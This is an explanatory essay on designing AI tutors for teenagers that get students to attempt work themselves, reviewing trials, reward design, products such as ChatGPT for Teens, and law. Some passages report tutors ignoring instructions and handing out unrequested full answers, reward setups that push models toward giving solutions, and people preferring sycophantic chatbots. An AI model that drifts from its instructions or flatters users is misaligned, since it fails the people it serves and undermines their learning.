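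A program that ignored this would mistakenly raise its estimate from 0.40 to 0.95 after two copied answers in a row, and it might move her on to harder work.

A run of correct answers doesn't guarantee that a student will remember the method. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested maths practice in which students aimed to get three answers right in a row. This rule got more students to three in a row but did not by itself improve their results on a later test. The results were more encouraging when the routine included AI help, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material the students had practised.

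Knowledge tracing also fits conversation poorly. It requires a series of answers marked right or wrong, whereas a student talking to a chatbot may reveal what she knows in half a sentence. Researchers now use language models to find and assess this evidence. But a single probability that a student has mastered a skill doesn't show whether she thinks a monthly fee is paid only once or is just frustrated, and these problems need different help.

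### Instructions and examples

The easiest way to make a chatbot follow the loop is to write instructions telling it to, as Bastani and colleagues did with GPT Tutor in Turkey. This can work well with adults. *StudentBench* (2026) gave each AI model one set of instructions for planning lessons and another for tutoring. Students preparing for the GRE, an admission test for graduate school, learned as much from these tutors as from human ones.

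Instructions need testing because models tend to slip back into answering. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, wanted an assistant that gave guidance by default and a full answer only on request. During development, the model often gave complete answers nobody had asked for, so they wrote 55 sample messages and revised the instructions until it handled all of them properly three times over. Adak and colleagues describe further problems in long conversations, where tutors drifted from the level of difficulty they were told to use and models hardly changed their teaching in response to a student's errors. Designers also have to test how the model responds when students press for the answer.

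Developers can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples. These might be long tutoring conversations, or pairs of replies in which the better one gives a hint and the worse one gives the solution. The model then uses this teaching style by default and depends less on instructions. But in one study that Adak and colleagues cite, training on conversations between students and tutors made a model less accurate and worse at reasoning. A model can also copy a tutor's style without learning when to use it, and keep asking questions when the student needs an explanation.

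### Rewarding what the student can do later

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many replies and its developers reward those with good results. Much depends on which results they choose. Suppose these were the outcomes of two replies to the gym problem (the figures are invented):

| Reply | Chance that she finishes this problem | Chance that she solves the next one alone |
|---|---|---|
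| Full solution | 100% | 40% |
| Hint | 75% | 55% |

A model will learn to give hints instead of solutions if its reward depends on whether students solve the next problem rather than the current one. Adak and colleagues report that, in experiments by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, rewarding immediate success made a model give away more solutions, while stricter teaching requirements reduced the number of problems solved at the time. Scarlatos and colleagues rewarded both good teaching and the predicted chance that a student's next answer would be right.

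That chance was a prediction because training takes far more conversations than real students could supply. Developers mostly use simulated students, often played by another language model. A simulated student may act confused when it can already solve the problem, or may learn from every hint, so the tutor gets rewarded for hints that wouldn't help a real fourteen-year-old. It is also hard to tell which of forty replies helped a student pass a test three weeks later.

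The best evidence from real high-school students concerns a narrower use of reinforcement learning. In the trial by some of the Turkish study's researchers, software used it to choose the order of students' problems, so the gain came from better-chosen problems, not from better replies. The gain was about 0.15 SD from a five-month course. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, equated this with six to nine months of schooling, though Angel Chung, who created the tutor, called that conversion "not a perfect estimate".

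### Making students wait

Designers can also leave the chatbot as it is and control when students may open it. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a program that decides when to give access. They trained it on simulated students, whose knowledge they modeled with Bayesian knowledge tracing. They rewarded the program for opening the chatbot after a student had struggled and penalized it for opening the chatbot too early.

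They then tested it with 105 university students in Barcelona. Each student read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered multiple-choice questions on them. After a drawing game to take their minds off the texts, they took a test without AI.

| Access to the chatbot | Average number of requests | Score without AI, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.3 | 4.0 |
| When the program allowed it | 2.5 | 5.1 |
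| Never | 0 | 5.3 |

Students with timed access did clearly better than those who always had the chatbot (0.59 SD). But they did no better than students who never had it, and 43% of the timed-access group never used it. The result may mean only that people learn more from a text when they use a chatbot less. The experimenter also strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever it was available. There were only nine sessions, and everyone in a session got the same kind of access, so differences between sessions could explain some of the gap.

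In another experiment, students did worse when they had to wait for an AI tutor. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students preparing for an exam to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor from the start, or a textbook with a tutor they could use only after reading alone. According to *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, a summary of the experiment, access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD on average, and students who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait. They tended to consult it when they had difficulty.

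The two results can be reconciled. A compulsory reading period withholds help from a student who gets stuck in the second paragraph, while Rotter and colleagues designed their program to respond to failed attempts. The students in Barcelona could also easily avoid the reading by pasting their questions into the chatbot. A wait probably helps when it makes a student try something she would otherwise skip, but it may only hold her up if she is already trying. Neither experiment included teenagers at school.

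### Showing people what they have handed over

Maier and colleagues tried to influence how people use a chatbot without restricting it. Their 704 participants were British adults practising fractions. After each practice problem, some received metacognitive feedback, which is information that helps people judge and direct their own thinking. It was a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and something to watch for in the next problems. Others earned 10 points for a right answer reached alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. Participants then took a final test without AI.

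| Group | Practice problems on which people requested the full answer | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the groups with AI, feedback roughly halved the odds that people would request a full answer and raised their odds of answering correctly on the test by about half. The evidence is borderline, however. Maier and colleagues had announced beforehand that they would look for an effect only in the direction they predicted, which makes one easier to find. Under the usual two-sided standard, the margin of error for the effect on test answers just includes no effect. People who got feedback did about as well as those who practised without AI, so the feedback is better seen as a way to prevent a loss from using a chatbot than as a way to gain from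 it.

Feedback didn't stop people from requesting a first full answer, but it lowered the chance that they would request another on the next problem from 70% to 56%. The points made people use the assistant less, but those who did use it still mostly wanted the answer. A possible explanation, based on self-determination theory, is that the feedback gave people a reason and left the choice to them, while the points worked as a mild penalty.

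The assistant's default may also have mattered. Access to AI did no detectable harm in this experiment, and fewer than 40% of people with ordinary access ever requested a full answer. In the fraction experiments where typing "answer?" was enough to get one, 61% used the chatbot mainly for answers. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to request the solution explicitly discouraged some people.

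A general-purpose chatbot could give such feedback while still answering every request. It might tell the girl with the gym problem that four times this week it wrote the equation and she solved it, then ask whether she wants to write the next one. She might take this seriously at first but ignore it by the tenth time. The experiment was too short to show how quickly the effect wears off.

### LearnLM in five British schools

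Google and Eedi, which runs a maths website for schools, tested LearnLM, Google's fine-tuned model for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). Students who got the first question on a topic wrong received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on their group. The website randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or LearnLM. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and could change it before the student saw it.

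| Result after the help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most informative, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's lead over written hints was 28 percentage points when students retried the question they had just discussed, but only 10 points on the next topic. Reporting only the retries would make that lead look nearly three times as large. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors is less certain, with a margin of error from 1.4 points below the human tutors to 12.4 points above them.

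Eedi had already matched each wrong option to a likely misconception and gave LearnLM that information, so much of the diagnosis was done before the conversation began. Tutors also reviewed LearnLM's 3,617 messages, approving about three quarters unchanged and finding only five factual errors. Their edits most often changed the pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience. One tutor described the typical reaction as "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" A chatbot without a human checking its messages might have annoyed students more and taught them less.

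### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger trial without that kind of checking. Ghahramani (2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. The trial enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes spent two of their four weekly maths lessons using Guided Learning, a setting in which Google's chatbot Gemini mostly asks questions. The other classes had their usual lessons.

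Classes with Gemini gained 0.26 SD more on a maths test written and run by an outside organisation, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress. That figure is large because it is based on typical progress in poorer countries, which works out to only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

Stronger students benefited more. Google estimates that a student who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, while one who started one SD below would gain only about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that motivation, reading and experience with computers held weaker students back. Students have to read a lot when a tutor teaches by asking written questions.

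The trial tested a way of teaching more than it tested a chatbot. Teachers set the aims and wrote the opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed their findings, much as Kapur's classes discussed their failed formulas. Teachers in both groups had the same training, so training alone can't explain the gain, but pair work and new equipment might explain part of it. Only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave a direct solution, so students had little to copy. About 7% of those who enrolled are missing from the final test, based on figures in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials. A loss of that size would matter mainly if weaker students had dropped out of one group more than the other.

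### The course assistant that lowered grades

An AI tutor can lower grades even if it has a teaching mode. In a trial by Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland, grades were lower in classes with an AI assistant that drew on each course's own materials. Instructors could set it to explain directly or to act as a tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the university had asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students.

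About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, 11% were for practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% were for comments on their own work. The tutoring loop starts with a student's attempt, but these students rarely showed the assistant their attempts. Their participation in online discussions, quizzes and assignments was also 0.90 SD lower than that of students in classes without the assistant. Users were more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructors fewer questions.

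This suggests that the assistant did harm by replacing other parts of the course. But if quizzes and discussions counted towards the grade, students who skipped them would lose marks even if they had learned just as much. The trial also randomised only 30 instructors. The evidence of a loss was clearest among sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant.

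By contrast, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that when instructors designed their own uses of AI for their classes, students scored 0.32 SD higher on assessments that were mostly supervised exams on paper. The common factor with the trial in Sierra Leone may be that a teacher planned what the AI was for. In Maryland, instructors chose the materials and the mode, but students decided what to use the assistant for.

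Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied Goblins, an AI maths tutor, with 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona, whose teachers chose the problems. Half the students solved at least two problems a week, which is unusual for educational software. Barshay reports that these students scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar students who solved fewer. More motivated students may have done more problems, so this doesn't show that Goblins caused the difference.

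### The same loop in a quarrel

All these trials concern schoolwork. The following exchange illustrates how the loop might apply to a quarrel, but nobody has tested it. It involves the sixteen-year-old who showed classmates an embarrassing message from a friend, here called Sam.

The boy writes that Sam is ignoring him over a joke, and asks for a text that will fix it. The chatbot says it can help and asks what he would send if he had to write something now. He types, "Sorry you got so upset, it was only a joke."

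That apology blames Sam, but the boy may know this and be too embarrassed to admit fault. So the chatbot asks, "What do you think Sam is most angry about?" The boy replies that Sam can't take a joke. He doesn't seem to have thought about Sam's side, so the chatbot offers one fact to start from: "He sent that to you, and then other people read it. What do you think school was like for him the next day?"

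"Bad, I suppose," he writes. "He wouldn't know who'd seen it." The chatbot asks whether his draft would tell Sam he understands that. He deletes the draft and writes, "I shouldn't have shown people your message. I'd be angry too." The chatbot says this version is clear about what he did and doesn't change the wording. Then it asks what he will do if Sam doesn't answer. He decides to wait until Monday and talk to him at lunch.

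A month later he returns after an argument with his sister. This time the chatbot asks only what he has worked out so far. If he starts with how his sister saw the argument, he needs very little help.

The unaided test here is Monday's conversation, which the chatbot won't see. The chatbot also has no correct answer to compare his with, so it can't calculate a probability that he has mastered apologising. It has only his side of the story, too. If Sam had been tormenting him for months, questions about Sam's feelings would be the wrong help, and the chatbot should find out whether he is safe and which adult knows about it. He may also keep asking whether Sam will forgive him. The chatbot could say once that nobody can know yet and ask what he wants to do in the meantime.

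### When the chatbot should just answer

In an emergency, asking what the teenager has tried so far wastes time, and any teaching can wait. If a girl writes that her friend has swallowed a lot of pills, the chatbot should tell her at once to call the emergency services and stay with her friend. It should be just as direct if she is in danger herself.

Some students need help that is never withdrawn. A boy with dyslexia may have a chatbot read his history chapters aloud, and a girl who can't use her hands may dictate her essays to one. Withdrawing that help would keep them from learning history and writing. The boy might also want to practise reading, but he and his teachers should decide when. A chatbot shouldn't make him sound out a chapter just because it has classed reading as a skill to build.

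Teenagers also have plenty of tasks they have no reason to learn from. Maier and colleagues give the examples of drafting an email, filling in a tax return and sorting data, where the person wants a complete answer. A sixteen-year-old who has to alphabetize 200 names for a school play gains nothing from a hint.

The wording of a request doesn't always show which kind of task it is. A student who asks how much flour she needs for 30 people, when the recipe serves four, may be baking for a school fair or doing homework on ratios. Maier and colleagues suggest that when someone pastes in a homework problem, the assistant could explain the idea and then ask whether they want to try it themselves or see the whole solution. That question would delay the student by only a few seconds if she were baking, and if she were doing homework, she could still choose to see the solution but wouldn't get it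 by default.

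## Will teenagers use a chatbot that makes them work, and who should decide?

A fourteen-year-old whose chatbot asks her to try the gym problem herself can paste the problem into another chatbot that will solve it for free. A tutor that withholds answers can only teach students who keep using it.

Developers tend to test tutors on conversations in which the student cooperates. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared such conversations with everyday use, across 9,490 chats. A language model rated how far students went along with the tutor, from −1 (they ignored its questions and set their own direction) to +1 (they answered them). The four collections made for testing tutors averaged 0.59 to 0.80. Two tutors that university students used for their own work averaged only 0.30 and 0.36, although both had instructions to give hints. Ignoring a chatbot's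 question doesn't feel rude the way ignoring a human tutor's does.

Students may also turn to another chatbot. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 132 American undergraduates solved programming problems with one of four AI assistants. Each assistant either asked only questions or gave short explanations, and either could or couldn't see the student's code. The one that could see the code but only asked questions got the lowest rating for helping students finish the tasks (3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the others). Of the students who had it, 23% also used another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

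*Comparing the Impact of Pedagogy-Informed Custom and General-Purpose GAI Chatbots* (2026) found that students interacted more often with a chatbot that asked questions than with a general-purpose one. But a high message count is poor evidence that students like a tutor, because getting through a problem takes more messages when the tutor replies with questions. In Eastwood and colleagues' experiment, students whose assistant asked questions without seeing their code sent 11 messages per problem, about twice as many as the others.

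### The tutor in Tennessee

Rival chatbots are only part of the problem, because students in Tennessee seldom used a tutor that was already on their screens during lessons. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools, where students who were behind in maths had extra sessions every day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo asked questions and gave hints, but did not supply answers. The other grades had their usual extra help, which often included other practice software.

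In the second year, the researchers could match messages to exercises for 563 students. Almost all of them (96%) used Khanmigo at some point. But the typical (median) student sent it messages on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages contained little maths:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
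| A number or short phrase in reply to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request, such as help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A question about the maths, or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or something similar | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short replies are hard to interpret. A student who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible, but a tutor that asks questions invites answers like that. One student demanded the answer, arguing that there was no point in redoing an exercise that was already wrong. Help after a mistake comes too late for someone who cares only about the mark.

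Maths scores rose by about 0.06 SD per school year, and the evidence for even this gain is borderline. The gain is about what earlier research would predict from the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI. The trial changed the exercises and the tutor together, so it can't show what Khanmigo added. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a gain of 0.14 SD, the estimate for a student who took part throughout the second year. That estimate is also for the whole programme, which was mostly practice. Khan had earlier said that Khanmigo was "a non-event" for many students, according to WSB-TV's *Khan Academy’s founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*.

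In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, easier to notice by having the chat window open automatically, but students used it no more than before. A later redesign makes Khanmigo more active during practice, but schools received it after the trial had ended. Human encouragement had little effect in a Stanford study of younger children, described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026). The children were supposed to use an AI reading tutor for an hour a week, but even those with a person to encourage them averaged less than ten minutes.

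### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI has tried to build the tutor into the chatbot that teenagers already use. On 18 August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which includes Study Mode, a setting that guides students with questions and hints. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if its software estimates that they are under 18. A homework reminder can appear when a teenager seems to be getting ChatGPT to do an assignment. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study Mode.

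These features encourage effort without requiring it. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* says that the reminders "may suggest" Study Mode and that Study Hours do not block access to ChatGPT. Parents who link their account to their child's can go further. They can turn on Study Mode for every new chat, according to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, or set Quiet Hours that limit access to ChatGPT. They cannot read the conversations, though OpenAI may notify them when it detects a serious risk. When a parent sends an invitation to link accounts, the teenager has to accept it, so the strictest settings depend partly on the teenager's consent.

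Age is also an awkward cutoff. If the software mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult has to prove their age through an outside company. A student who turns 18 may lose the study defaults and the link to a parent's account, perhaps a few months before final exams.

Weldon's *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* presents two opinions collected by the education news site EdSurge. Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, requested a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*, and ChatGPT prompted her to think about the characters instead. She liked that, but wouldn't use the product in a classroom. She thought that OpenAI had designed it partly to reduce its own liability, and that teenagers who want shortcuts will still find them. Annie, an eleventh-grader in Alabama, liked practising Spanish with it because nobody in her family speaks the language. She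 complained that in long conversations it seemed to stop following her instructions about how to teach. Annie wanted to learn Spanish, so we can't infer much from her approval about what a student who only wants to finish a worksheet would do.

Other companies have similar modes. Google's Gemini has Guided Learning, which Pearson's *What is Gemini’s ‘Guided Learning’ and ChatGPT’s ‘Study mode’?* (2026) compares with Study Mode. Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode. Glasp, which makes a web-highlighting tool, considers it the strictest of the three about withholding answers. Students usually have to choose such a mode themselves, but in Sierra Leone, where Guided Learning raised maths scores, teachers chose it for the class.

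Public usage figures mostly show which chatbot students open, not which mode they use. Securly, which monitors students' internet use for schools, counted 2.25 million student conversations with AI in 1,454 American school districts. Securly's *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days* attributes 38.7% of them to Gemini, 37.2% to ChatGPT, 19.4% to Securly's own chatbot and 4.7% to all other educational AI tools. Districts influence these shares by deciding which tools to allow. Still, if students mostly open general-purpose chatbots, those chatbots' default settings will affect far more students than a better separate tutor would.

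The publisher McGraw Hill reports that 77% of students who try the AI reading assistant in its digital books use it again. The company is describing its own product, and the figure leaves out students who never tried it. Khanmigo would also look popular by a similar measure.

### What companies gain from use

A company that charges by the month earns more when students keep needing it, whereas the purpose of fading help is to make it unnecessary. The study company Chegg offers a subscription for $19.99 a month, according to Michigan Public's *So long, study guides?* (2025). At that price, a student who learns algebra in two months and cancels pays about $40, while one who still needs help after ten months pays about $200. A good tutor can also keep students subscribed by teaching them the next subject, such as geometry after algebra, so it's impossible to tell from the bill whether a student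 has moved on to new material or still needs help with the old.

Satisfaction is no better a measure of learning. Students tend to like help that saves them effort, just as adults tend to prefer sycophantic chatbots. Teenagers' conversations may also contribute to later models. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists a setting that allows this and is on by default. If developers treat a satisfied user as a success, such data will favour answers over hints.

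Companies also have reasons to be stricter. Parents and schools often choose or pay for the product, and they want students to learn. The Tennessee district paid about $15 per student per year for Khan Academy with Khanmigo, no matter how often students asked for help. But a company that makes its chatbot stricter may lose teenagers to a competitor, so it has a reason to want a rule that applies to every company.

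### Protection or paternalism?

The case for protective defaults is that students judge their own learning badly, as they did in the Turkish and English experiments. Copying brings immediate relief, but the harm shows up weeks later in an exam. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that students neglected Khanmigo partly because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and benefits. Adults already decide that fourteen-year-olds will study algebra, so it's a small step to decide that their software will prompt them to attempt it. Tes' *AI risks harming pupils’ ability to learn, research finds* (2025) reports that Tom Richmond, a former government adviser in England, has warned of a "cognitive collapse" if pupils and teachers stop thinking hard about their work.

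Neagu and colleagues argue, however, that ignoring a tutor's questions is not always bad for learning. Often the tutor's approach doesn't fit what the student is trying to achieve, and some students may be working out what help they need. A girl who has been stuck for two hours may need the answer to see where she went wrong, but if she has only just given the problem to the chatbot, it has no record of those two hours. She may also have reasonably decided to finish her chemistry quickly and spend the evening on history, a choice that an adult would not have to justify to the software.

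The decision also involves children's rights. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the United States has not ratified, gives children the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a California social media bill would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

This objection is much stronger against bans than against study defaults. A ban on chatbots can keep a teenager from information about contraception or her rights at work that she may not be able to get elsewhere, whereas getting a hint before the solution to 20 + 15m = 19m delays her by about a minute. The default is harder to defend if she can't turn it off, or if the software treats a question about her own wages as homework.

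Some designs let the teenager decide in advance. A sixteen-year-old could set Study Hours for the coming week on Sunday, when she is rested and thinking about her exams. To get a quick answer on Wednesday evening, she would have to go against her own plan. She could also tell the chatbot that she wants to pass Friday's chemistry quiz without help but doesn't care about learning to format her geography poster. It could then give her hints for chemistry and format the poster immediately. According to self-determination theory, she should be more likely to keep to a goal she chose herself. Chegg already builds its service around goals, which it compares to the weekly targets in fitness apps. However, a target of passing a quiz without help measures learning, unlike a target of five sessions a week, which measures use.

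A chatbot can also withhold the answer at first and provide it later. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a tutor for mathematical proofs that asked guiding questions when students pasted in their homework, but gave the solution if they kept asking. This helps students who really need the answer, but it teaches the others that they can get it by asking repeatedly. It would be better for the tutor to require an attempt before giving the solution.

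It seems justified for a chatbot to give hints by default to a 13-year-old practising what her class is learning, with the solution available after an attempt. By 17, students should mostly control the setting, since they will soon have to manage without defaults chosen by others.

### What the law covers

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on minors' use of chatbots on 10 September 2026. According to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), it will limit how long minors can use chatbots and require safety plans and built-in mental health resources. Operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act. OpenAI supported the law, which is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT.

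These provisions concern safety, and the time limits may also help with dependence. None of them requires a chatbot to leave work to the student. A time limit could favour chatbots that give answers, because a student can copy a solution in ten seconds, while working through the same problem with a tutor might take twenty minutes. The law also doesn't protect teenagers in other states.

Britain's Online Safety Act is also about harmful content. It covers AI services that search live websites or let users share content with one another, and requires them to protect children from material such as pornography and encouragement of suicide or eating disorders.

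England also has rules about skill, though they are guidance, not law. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, products for schools and colleges should start with hints, ask for the learner's own first step, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often each student leaves the thinking to the AI, which could help teachers notice students who get stuck or copy. To limit emotional dependence, products should not try to form personal relationships with students or claim to have feelings.

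The standards don't cover a teenager using an ordinary chatbot at home, where much of the copying happens. They also require products not to give complete worked examples by default, which is stricter than the evidence supports, because novices often learn more from a worked example than from a problem they can't start. Because school products must not prompt students to talk about personal or sensitive matters, a chatbot that followed the standards could not ask the boy in the earlier example what Sam was angry about.
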